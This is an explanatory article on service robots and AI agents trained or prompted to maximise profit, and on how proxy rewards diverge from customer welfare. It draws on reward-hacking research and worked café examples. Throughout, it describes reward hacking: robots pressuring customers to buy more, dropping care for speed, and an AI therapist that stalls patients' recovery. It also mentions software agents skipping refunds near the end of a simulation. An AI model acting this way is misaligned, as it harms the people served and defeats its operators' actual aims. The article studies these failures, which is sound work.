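# Service robots rewarded only for money: how financial proxy rewards diverge from customer satisfaction and retention

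## What is a proxy reward, and why do service businesses choose money?

A service robot does useful work for people outside the factory, such as guiding visitors, carrying trays, cleaning floors or making drinks. Some follow fixed instructions, while others learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. This method requires a number, called the reward, that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. Designers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a proxy reward, which is based on something they can measure instead.

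A café might put a robot behind its counter to greet customers, take orders, suggest extras and hand over the cups. The till records what each customer pays, software subtracts the cost of serving them, and the robot's learning algorithm receives the difference, the margin on that visit, as its only reward. The owner also wants customers to enjoy their coffee and come back, and probably assumes that if the robot earns well, people like it.

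The café is invented, but some real shops already use robots to make coffee. In August 2026 the Chinese retailer JD.com opened one where robots grind, brew, pour and hand over every drink, according to Global Times' *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing* (2026). It made 202 cups in one hour shortly before it opened. Such shops are still a small part of the trade. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Hospitality came second, and most of its robots guide people, give information or provide a video link to someone elsewhere. These figures cover only 238 suppliers, not the whole industry. The federation's German release on the previous year's sales, *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*, also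 mentions robots that promote sales in shops and shopping centres, and describes food and drink preparation as a new use.

Software service agents do counter work without a robot arm, such as answering questions, taking bookings, recommending products and settling refunds. The Beijing shop also has an ordering app, and the company plans a feature that will recommend how much caffeine a customer should have, given their health.

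### Reward, policy and horizon

A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. In the café, that number is the margin on each visit. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as skipping small talk when the queue is long or offering a pastry to someone who orders an espresso. The robot learns by trying actions, recording the reward that follows and shifting its policy towards the actions that brought more. The designers write the reward function, and the robot learns to offer a pastry without anyone programming it to.

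The algorithm tries to maximize the cumulative reward, the sum of rewards over many orders. Designers have to decide how far ahead that sum runs, a distance called the horizon. They can end the sum at a fixed point, such as after the next 1,000 orders or when the robot's rental contract expires (more and more firms rent their robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *service robots see global growth boom*). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that under a fixed horizon the policy may change as the end approaches. If a customer leaves annoyed on the last afternoon of the contract and never returns, the robot's cumulative reward does not fall.

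The other common option is to let the sum run on without end and shrink the later rewards. Designers pick a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and multiply by it once for every further step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, the next reward counts at 90% of its value and the one ten steps ahead at about 35%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ close to zero short-sighted, while one with γ close to one gives much more weight to the future. The choice of γ can change which action is best for the robot, even when the rewards stay the same. In an example from the older survey, one action is best over the next 1,000 steps and a different one is best under a discount factor of 0.2.

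*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a reward still matters. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, the example used in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

How much time a hundred steps covers depends on what counts as a step. If each order is a step, a hundred steps take half an hour at the Beijing shop's record pace. If a regular comes back 2,000 orders later, the margin on her next coffee is multiplied by $0.99^{2000}$, about two billionths, before it is added to the sum. If each week is a step, the same discount factor of 0.99 covers roughly two years of her purchases. A designer who treats each order as a step and copies an ordinary discount factor from a textbook can therefore unintentionally give almost no weight to sales from customers who return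 next week.

### Why designers need a proxy

Suppose the owner's real goal is satisfied customers. The true reward function, written $R^*$, then gives every action in every situation its real worth. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody has access to $R^*$ in practice. A system must instead learn from an approximation that someone wrote by hand or inferred from human feedback.

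Better sensors would not let a robot measure customer satisfaction directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning and motor feedback as typical robot sensors. The café robot can use such readings to work out where the customer is standing, how long she has waited and whether the cup is in her hand. It cannot observe whether the service met her needs and expectations, and she may not know herself until she has left and tasted the coffee. A smile recorded by the camera would be only another proxy for her satisfaction.

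Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards, is a respectable theoretical reason for wanting a single number. If he is right, a suitable number exists for any goal, but it need not be the money a business takes in.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that come up under some base policy, meaning a reference way of behaving. In the café, the natural base policy is whatever the human baristas used to do. When they worked there, customers may well have been happy on the days when sales were high. The owner trusts sales as a measure because of that record, which covers only the kinds of things the baristas did.

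### Why money

Money is a practical choice of reward because businesses already record their sales. Elite Robots (2026), a Shanghai manufacturer, advertises its RoboBarista coffee kiosk with "sales analytics", remote monitoring and automatic cleaning, but lists no measure of satisfaction among the kiosk's management features.

Money also arrives within seconds of the order, so the algorithm can connect it with the suggestion or greeting that came just before. A review might come three days later, from one customer in fifty, and cover the whole visit.

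Money is also convenient because cumulative reward is a sum, and amounts of money can be meaningfully added. An extra pastry, a faster queue and less spilt milk can all be counted in the same unit. Star ratings cannot be added this way, since two three-star visits are not equivalent to one six-star visit. Somebody would also have to decide how many seconds of waiting a friendly greeting is worth, whereas prices appear to have settled such questions already.

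Finally, owners report financial results to lenders, investors and the tax office. A manager will judge whether the robot was worth buying by its financial return (money earned less costs), whatever the robot's reward is, so it is convenient if the reward matches that figure.

These are good reasons to choose money. Customers pay voluntarily and can go elsewhere if they are unhappy, so revenue is some indication of satisfaction. But the convenience of using money as a reward doesn't show how well revenue indicates satisfaction, or whether it still will once a learning algorithm is trained to increase revenue.

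### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities rely on it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. In the café, contented customers used to order a second cup, so takings rose with contentment. An algorithm that directly maximizes takings will use that method and any other that raises them, such as adding an extra that the customer has to notice and decline. The law is a rule of thumb and can't be used to predict how fast or how far the link will weaken.

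Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers what it stood for. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute described a simulated cyclist that earned reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away from it, so it circled near the starting point. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues included reward hacking in a list of five practical problems in AI safety. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition does not require the agent to be cunning. The paper also proves that almost no proxy is immune.

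Definitions of reward hacking vary somewhat. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* applies the term as soon as the proxy greatly overrates even one action in one situation. By that standard, the café's reward could count as hacked because it overrates a trick the robot has never tried. Skalse and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging a robot at work because it concerns what optimisation leads to.

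### A reward in training, a goal in a prompt

So far, money has been a number used to update the robot's policy. Many current systems are instead given a money goal in a prompt, the written instructions for a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An operator writes in the prompt that the model should run a shop at a profit, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model may read its bank balance and adjust its actions during the session, but no algorithm uses the balance to retrain it, and how it responds to the word "profit" depends on its earlier training.

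Evidence on money-driven agents covers both robots trained on money and models prompted to maximise profit. People often use the word "goal" for both, but they support different conclusions. If the café robot learns from margins alone, and for long enough, its courtesy is reliable only where it raises margins or costs nothing. A prompted model may stay courteous even when this loses money, because its makers trained it to be courteous. It may also follow the instruction to "maximise profit" more literally than the operator meant. If it cheats a customer, that is evidence of how this model handles such an instruction, but only indirect evidence of what training on money would produce. Similarly, good behaviour from a prompted model does not show that a robot trained on money would behave well.

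### Misaligned with whom?

People call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what it should, which always depends on whose aims it is judged against. The café has at least three parties. The owner wants financial return. Customers want good coffee at a fair price from a machine that is safe and keeps their data private. Staff want to keep their jobs and have tolerable working conditions.

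A robot that talks customers into larger cups than they wanted may suit the owner this month but fail the customers. It may also fail the owner if she wants to build a business over ten years. For an owner who cares only about profit, the margin on a visit is a proxy for long-term profit, not for customer satisfaction. JD.com's planned caffeine adviser raises the same issue on a small scale, because advice to stop at two cups may be good for the customer but loses a sale.

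Some interests may not affect revenue at all. EHL Hospitality Insights' *6 main ethical concerns of service robots and human interaction* (2022) reports a survey that scored concerns about service robots from 1 to 7. Job loss ranked highest, averaging 5.25, just ahead of privacy at 5.09. Yet concern about jobs made no important difference to whether people intended to use a robot, while trust in the robot's safety made the most difference. If intentions carry over into purchases, which a survey can't establish, then the concern that people rated highest, and share with staff, would not show up in revenue.

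Four experiments in *Some agents are more similar than others* (Leiño Calleja, Schepers and Nijssen, 2023) found that people see robots in customer-facing jobs as less customer-oriented than human employees, because they rate the robots lower on competence and warmth. Customers may also associate such robots with cost-cutting. In price negotiations, however, Leiño Calleja and colleagues expect customers to be more suspicious of the human, because they know a salesperson wants the most profitable deal and may find it hard to imagine a robot with the same motive. A robot that learns only from margins is trained to seek that deal too, and its customers may be less wary.

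## How does a robot rewarded only for money come to neglect its customers?

Suppose a regular visits the café once a week, and on each visit the robot can either *attend* to her or *press* her to buy more. Attending means getting her order right without suggesting anything else. Pressing means suggesting a larger cup and then, more than once, a pastry. The table shows the results of each choice, using invented round numbers.

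| | Attend | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on this visit | 4 | 6 |
| Her satisfaction, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Her chance of coming back next week | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In this simplified illustration, the customer's chance of coming back depends only on how the robot treated her on her most recent visit, and once she misses a week she never returns.

If the robot's reward is only the margin on the current visit, it learns to press, because pressing earns 6 instead of 4. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, since pressing is the best policy for that reward.

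The answer changes when the sum includes her later visits. Let $V$ be the total margin the café can expect from her when she walks in. A robot that always attends earns 4 now, and with a chance of 0.9 it will be in the same position next week, with $V$ still to come:

$$V = 4 + 0.9V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40$$

For a robot that always presses, the same reasoning gives 6/(1−0.7) = 20. These two totals are the customer's lifetime value, without discounting. She makes an average of ten visits in the first case and about three and a third in the second. The pressing robot makes 50% more on each visit but half as much from each customer overall.

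The owner might not notice for some time. Suppose she ran two cafés, one with each policy, and compared the total margin per customer from two equal groups of newcomers. After five weeks the pressing robot would still be slightly ahead, at 16.6 against 16.4. The attending robot would overtake it in the sixth week, at 18.7 against 17.6, so a one-month trial would lead her to choose the wrong robot.

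### How far ahead the robot must look

With a discount factor γ for each week, always attending is worth 4/(1−0.9γ) and always pressing is worth 6/(1−0.7γ). The choice flips where the two are equal:

$$4(1-0.7\gamma) = 6(1-0.9\gamma), \quad \text{so} \quad 2.6\gamma = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma = \frac{10}{13} \approx 0.77$$

At that value of γ, both policies are worth 13, and the effective horizon is a little over four weeks. The robot presses if γ is lower and attends if it is higher.

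How hard this condition is to meet depends on the length of a time step. With weekly steps, the discount factor only has to exceed 0.77. At 0.77, a coffee sold in four weeks' time is worth about a third of one sold today, and few owners are that impatient. But with one step per order, and 2,000 orders between two of her visits, the factor has to exceed 0.99987 before the robot attends to her.

### The last two weeks of a contract

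Suppose the robot has a rental contract with a fixed end date, and margins count equally until then, with no discounting. Pressing brings in 2 more today but lowers the customer's chance of coming back by 0.2. Attending therefore earns more overall only if a returning customer is worth more than 10 over the following weeks, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. We can find when that holds by working backwards from the customer's final visit.

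| Weeks left after this visit | Value of those weeks | Total if the robot attends now | Total if it presses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | **6** |
| 1 | 6 | 9.4 | **10.2** |
| 2 | 10.2 | **13.18** | 13.14 |
| 3 | 13.18 | **15.86** | 15.23 |

The higher total in each row becomes the value of the following weeks in the next row. At her final visit no weeks follow, so the robot presses. When one week follows, it is worth only 6, so the robot presses again. When two weeks follow, they are worth 10.2 and attending has the higher total, but the difference is so small that a robot learning from noisy sales data might not detect it. The robot therefore attends at every weekly visit except the last two of the contract, when it presses.

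On a one-year contract, this affects two visits out of 52. A robot on a two-week rental at a pop-up shop would press throughout. Either way, the owner bears a cost that the robot's reward doesn't include. If the next robot always attends, a customer who comes back is worth 40 to her, so pressing at the final visit earns 2 and costs her 0.2 × 40 = 8. The same incentive applies to any courtesy that costs money now and pays off later, and some software agents have skipped refunds near the end of a simulation.

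### Three gaps between margin and good service

The example shows three problems: the time horizon is too short, the harm is not measured, and the reward gives no weight to the customer's interest. These problems can occur together, but each needs a different fix.

A short horizon hurts even an owner who cares only about profit, because the café loses money it would have made later.

Even a robot with a long horizon, such as one with a discount factor of 0.99 per week, cannot account for harm that its data do not show. The calculation that favoured attending used the chances 0.9 and 0.7, which the robot does not know. Its till records only cups sold and prices. If a customer pays cash, the robot cannot link her visit next week to this one, so it cannot learn whether its manner affected her return.

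A more basic problem is that none of these calculations uses the satisfaction row of the first table, so replacing the 0.4 with zero would not change any result. The customer's satisfaction affects the robot's choice only if it changes whether she returns or what she spends. If pressed customers had a 0.85 chance of returning instead of 0.7, always pressing would also earn 40. With any higher chance, it would be the better policy over an unlimited horizon, however little customers enjoyed their visits. The obvious case is a customer with no other café nearby.

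*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a formal example in which a long horizon does not prevent misalignment. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so impatience cannot explain its behaviour. It moves between an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal state with a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state and usually waits a long time for another chance to reach the goal.

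Suppose the goal is worth 20, and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in a hundred. Because the intermediate step leads to the goal, the designer mistakenly gives it a reward of +1. An agent that stays on that step collects 1 per period, while one that continues to the goal averages about 0.2, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 in every period, the worst average any policy can get.

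The same paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It is rewarded for short periods in which the patient resists a compulsion such as handwashing, because these are steps towards a cure. A cured patient leaves and produces no further reward, so the therapist may earn the most by repeating the short exercises and never moving on to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, and they expect a well-meaning provider to notice and correct this particular fault. The café robot has a milder version of the same problem. For the customer, buying a drink is a means to having one she likes, but if the robot mixes up her order and she buys a second cup, it is rewarded for the margin on both.

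The reward can also leave out the interests of people other than the customer being served. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents among a self-driving car's stakeholders. In a café, the equivalent would be the people queuing behind a customer who is declining the robot's offer of a second pastry.

### Why a lost customer teaches the robot so little

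A standard difficulty in reinforcement learning is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a later reward. It is especially hard with lost customers. When the robot presses a customer, the extra 2 arrives within seconds and the log shows what earned it. The loss comes a week later, when the customer doesn't return. The till records only purchases, so nothing connects her absence with the action that caused it.

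Suppose the robot presses 100 customers and 30 never return. If it had attended to them instead, 10 would have left anyway, perhaps because they moved house. Pressing therefore drove away about 20 customers, but nobody can tell which 20 of the 30. The owner can detect the effect only by comparing groups of customers she can identify. To meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), she would have to follow about 60 customers in each group, which is feasible for a café with a loyalty card. Customers also skip weeks for holidays, so she would have to wait before counting anyone as lost.

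The illustration also leaves out differences in how much pressure customers tolerate. Those who dislike it most will probably leave first. After a few months, the robot is learning mainly from people who don't mind the pressure, and a survey at the counter reaches the same people.

A study of a robot in a Japanese shopping mall shows how strongly learning depends on the signal that arrives right after an encounter. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) had a 28-centimetre humanoid give visitors directions in one of six speaking styles: slow, normal or fast, each either concise or detailed. The software counted each style's successes and failures. Before each conversation, it used those counts to draw a random but plausible success rate for each style, then chose the style with the highest rate. The draws varied widely for styles with few trials, so the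 robot kept trying them.

The team ran this procedure with three definitions of success: a visitor rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with a goodbye or thanks, and a conversation of at least two turns. The team used each definition for 480 encounters, and the robot learned to speak differently under each. None of the definitions was financial. The software received each result as soon as the encounter ended, so whether a visitor ever approached the robot again could not affect what it learned.

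Researchers have trouble following customers over time as well. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks in bakery stores* (2022) reports signs that when human clerks joined in, a robot's recommendations were more persuasive and customers had a better impression of it. But the researchers could not collect questionnaires from customers who had dealt with the robot more than once, who could have shown whether the good impression lasted.

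### Do people avoid robots that treated them badly?

The café example assumes that treatment affects whether people return. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested this for a robot that gets an order wrong. 317 people watched a short video of one of two robots, then read an illustrated story in which Chris asks the robot for a Coke. In most versions, the robot brings a Sprite. It then apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, offers to look again or be shown a picture of a Coke, or simply answers "OK". In half of these versions, it has warned Chris beforehand that it might confuse the cans. There were 16 versions with the wrong drink and two, one for each robot, with the right drink. Each participant saw one version and rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied Chris would be and how willing Chris would be to use the service again.

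Willingness to return averaged 4.61 when the robot made no mistake and 2.58 when it made one and did nothing about it. Repairs helped somewhat, but none brought willingness close to the score for correct service. Across the versions with a mistake, it was 2.66 with no repair, 2.99 with a free drink, 3.06 with an apology and 3.12 with the offer of options. The improvement from the free drink fell just short of statistical significance, and the scores for the three repairs were too close to rank with confidence. The warning did not raise participants' ratings of how likely Chris was to return, although it improved their opinion of the robot.

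The free drink raised satisfaction most, from 2.16 to 2.68, while the offer of options, which scored highest for return, barely changed it. So the repair that most improves a customer's satisfaction with a visit is not necessarily the one most likely to bring her back.

A robot whose only reward is the margin on each visit would learn to stop giving the drink away, because doing so costs it the price of a drink. It might still apologise, at least when there is no queue, because an apology takes only a few seconds.

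The experiment only partly supports the link between how customers are treated and whether they return. Participants guessed what a fictional customer would do, and Lee and colleagues caution that reactions to real robots may differ. The harm in the experiment was also unintentional, whereas the café robot presses customers as a sales tactic, which they may resent more or hardly notice.

*Robots vs Humans* (Chan, 2025) studies a situation closer to selling. In three experiments, participants watched videos of a hotel check-in in which a robot or human receptionist offered a room upgrade, extra services, or both. They rated their intention to deal with the same receptionist again on a seven-point scale. For the upgrade alone, the robot scored 5.70 and the human 5.98, and the result for extra services alone was similar. When the receptionist offered both, the robot scored higher, at 5.91 against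 5.50.

These high scores give no sign that a robot with two things to sell puts people off, which is evidence against assuming that every sales pitch loses the café customers. But the receptionist in the videos also gave the guest a birthday present and a free late check-out, and put little pressure on the guest to buy. Chan did not test a version without selling, so her results cannot show how the offers affected people's willingness to return. Her text also reports 615 participants while the abstract reports 270, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

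Other research looks at the robot's manner. Across one field experiment and three online ones, *Being Alone or Together* found that customers who were alone felt more rapport with humanlike robots than accompanied customers did, but also found them eerier. Rapport and eeriness had opposite effects on their evaluations of the service, including satisfaction and intention to revisit. Leiño Calleja and colleagues compared a relational style, which builds trust and treats the customer as an individual, with a transactional one, which aims for a quick standard sale. These styles are fairly close to attending and pressing. The relational style narrowed the gap in perceived competence between robots and human staff, but the researchers measured how customer-oriented people thought the robot was, not whether they came back.

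Together these studies make it plausible that a robot's conduct affects whether customers return, but they don't show by how much. None of them tracked how many customers stayed away after a robot pressured them, so there are no measurements to compare with the café's return rates of 0.9 and 0.7. If the difference between those rates were smaller, pressuring customers could be more profitable even in the long run.

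### The nearest real case

Nobody appears to have published a design in which a service robot learns from money alone. *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest case, a trial in an Osaka bakery whose stated goal was to increase sales with two small robots. Human operators spoke through the robots, so no algorithm was learning from the sales. One robot greeted people at the entrance and the other recommended six kinds of bread inside. The trial ran for eleven days in July 2021. The robots worked from Thursday to Sunday in both weeks and were kept out of sight from Monday to Wednesday in between.

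The average customer spent 17.6% more than a year earlier on days with robots and 2.9% less on days without them. The number of customers had grown by about 16% over the year on both kinds of days, so the robots seem to have raised sales by selling more to each customer. The comparison is rough because all the days with robots fell between Thursday and Sunday.

The team also coded video of 380 customers second by second to see which of the robot's actions went with purchases. Describing a bread had no detectable link to purchases, but customers were more likely to buy when the robot told them to look at a particular bread and put it on their tray (an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no association). An algorithm that learned from the bakery's sales would probably have found this tactic too.

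The main measures in the bakery trial were sales, the behaviour of passers-by and what people did inside the shop. They did not include customer satisfaction or return visits. Even if Song and colleagues had tracked individual customers, the trial was so short that someone who bought bread once a week could have come back only once.

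## Why can optimising an incomplete reward leave people worse off than before?

A trial as short as the one in Osaka can also mislead because customers may really be better off while it runs, but end up worse off than before if the robot keeps learning from the same reward.

Suppose the café robot has ten units of time in every hour. It can use a unit for speed, by starting the next order sooner, or for care, by checking the order and answering questions. Write $s$ for the units that go to speed and $c$ for those that go to care, so that $s + c = 10$. Customers value both, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

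$$U = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}$$

where $U$, the true utility, is a number for how well off customers are. The robot's reward counts speed alone, because more cups an hour bring in more money. The robot starts from the split that the human baristas used, three units of speed and seven of care, and learns to shift one unit at a time.

| Speed (the reward) | Care | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
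| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | **4.47** |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, a fourth unit of speed adds 0.27 to utility and giving up the seventh unit of care removes 0.20, so customers gain from the exchange. At (9, 1), a tenth unit of speed adds 0.16 and giving up the last unit of care removes 1. The robot makes both exchanges because each raises its reward by one.

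If the owner ends her pilot at (5, 5), she correctly finds a shorter queue, higher takings and happier customers. She may reasonably conclude that the reward works and leave the robot to learn. Even at (7, 3), customers are no worse off than they were with the baristas. The last step brings a drop of 0.84, more than all the steps from the peak to (9, 1) combined, so she would get little warning from figures collected early in the decline.

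### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern does not depend on square roots or on having only two things to trade. Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, and people's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $s$ now stands for the whole list of attributes and $C$ also rises with each of them. Every attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.

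The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$, and increases with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually from its initial state, always within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about the robot's algorithm. In the café, $L$ is 2, $J$ is 1, speed plus care cannot exceed ten, and neither can fall below zero.

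If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has reached its lowest value there. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the proxy by reducing a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to improve one the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the outcome must be bad. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least $u$ has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

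If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any attribute $k$ it leaves out, and any utility level $u$, however low, there is a threshold $B$. If attribute $k$ can fall below $B$, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or lower. Since $u$ can be any amount below the initial utility, people can end up worse off than they began by any amount. Choosing different attributes for the proxy does not help as long as one is missing. Conversely, if the condition fails, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a path for the robot for which the guarantee does not hold.

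The café example shows why the theorem holds. If $u$ is 4.38, the utility at the start, the splits with at least that utility have three to seven units of speed, so the highest reward among them is 7. From there, the robot can move another unit from care to speed and earn 8. Every split with a reward above 7 has a utility below 4.38, so a robot that continues to the maximum reward must end with less utility than it started with. The general proof follows the same steps. Compactness guarantees that the proxy has a highest value among the acceptable states, and a low enough $b_k$ guarantees that the robot can exceed that value by taking more from attribute $k$.

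Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources spent on it. The compactness condition is met if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms and the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall close to zero. These are ordinary assumptions in economics. For example, the hundredth second saved in a queue is worth less than the first and usually takes more resources to save.

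Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises it, utility rises, levels off and then falls. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually leads to a loss. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5, while a system that divides everything equally between two attributes reaches about 14.

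### Conditions a real shop may not meet

The café robot cannot spend less than zero time on care, so utility cannot fall below 3.16. Whether customers end up worse off than before depends on what they value. If speed mattered twice as much to them, so that $U = 2\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}$, the baristas' split would give a utility of 6.11, and a robot that spent no time on care would give 6.32. Customers would be better off than before, though the reward would still be a poor one, because eight units of speed and two of care would give 7.07. The theorem rules out such cases by requiring that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

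If logarithms replace the square roots, however, the loss has no limit, because $\ln c$ falls without bound as $c$ approaches zero. The loss from a lukewarm coffee is probably closer to the square-root case, while the loss from serving cow's milk to someone with a severe allergy is closer to the logarithmic one. Many shops set floors on quality and safety through hygiene rules, fixed recipes or a limit on the force of the robot's arm. For example, a robot that cannot skip its cleaning cycle cannot trade cleanliness for speed.

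The model also assumes that lowering an attribute the reward omits always frees resources for one it includes. In a café, carelessness may take time. If a robot that never checks orders has to remake one drink in five, some checking makes it faster overall, and the robot will check only that much.

Money may be a less incomplete proxy than speed. A reward for margin gives some weight to careful service if careless service loses sales within the robot's horizon, while a reward for speed gives it none. The theorem does not cover a reward that includes an attribute but gives it too little weight.

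Finally, the harm occurs only if the robot keeps optimising an unchanged reward. In practice, training runs end, often well before the reward reaches its maximum, and owners notice problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility can keep rising if the robot leaves the attributes missing from its reward unchanged, or if people revise the proxy reward as the robot works. The theorem therefore gives a shop reason to expect trouble from long, unsupervised optimisation, but it doesn't estimate how soon the trouble would start or how large it would be.

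### When is an omission harmless?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether there is any exchange at all in which the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

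where $J$ is the cumulative reward that a policy can expect. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. In the café, attending and pressing are such a pair if the proxy is the margin on each visit and the true reward is satisfaction.

Their example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. A list of three numbers gives the reward for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, in that order.

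| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | No choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The proxy favours the attic alone (1 against 0) over bedroom and kitchen, which are truly worth more (2 against 1) |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any one |
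| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | The proxy favours attic and bedroom (2 against 1) over the kitchen, which is truly worth more (3 against 2.5) |

Leaving out the kitchen is harmless when the proxy still counts both other rooms, but only in the sense that the robot cannot raise its reward by making the house as a whole worse. It may still never clean the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omissions are acceptable if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing that remains. This is only a rough guide. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 2, 3 and 1.5, and the proxy omits the 1.5. The proxy then scores cleaning the room worth 3 above cleaning the other two, which are truly worth 3.5 together. A designer has to compare whole combinations of rooms to be sure that an omission is acceptable.

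So far the robot has either cleaned a room or not, which gives it eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, if at least two lead to different behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

The omission in the table's first row was harmless only because the robot had so few options. It can become harmful once the robot can also vary how often it does things. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on six days in ten, while another cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 a day and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

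Skalse and colleagues' general theorem covers every set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. This is because a cumulative reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. Outside those two cases, the robot can adjust these frequencies slightly in a way that raises one sum and lowers the other.

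Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. This matters because many learning systems choose actions by probability and adjust the probabilities in small steps.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves behaviour that the robot would never discover, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. Their proofs also cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some published cases, the true reward rose alongside the proxy and then collapsed, more sharply than in the café table.

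Skalse and colleagues show that a harmful exchange is almost always available, without assuming scarce resources or diminishing value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need both assumptions, but they show that the robot ends up making the exchange. An incomplete reward is not the only cause of such losses. Marklund and colleagues rewarded an agent for a means to its goal, and it also settled on the worst possible policy.

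### Workers paid for what their employers can measure

Managers had this problem with human staff long before service robots existed. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of an essay he first published in 1975, collected cases from politics, medicine, universities and business. In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones often kept quiet, so new staff in several sections soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr listed several causes, including managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their habit of rewarding the parts of a job that are easiest to see.

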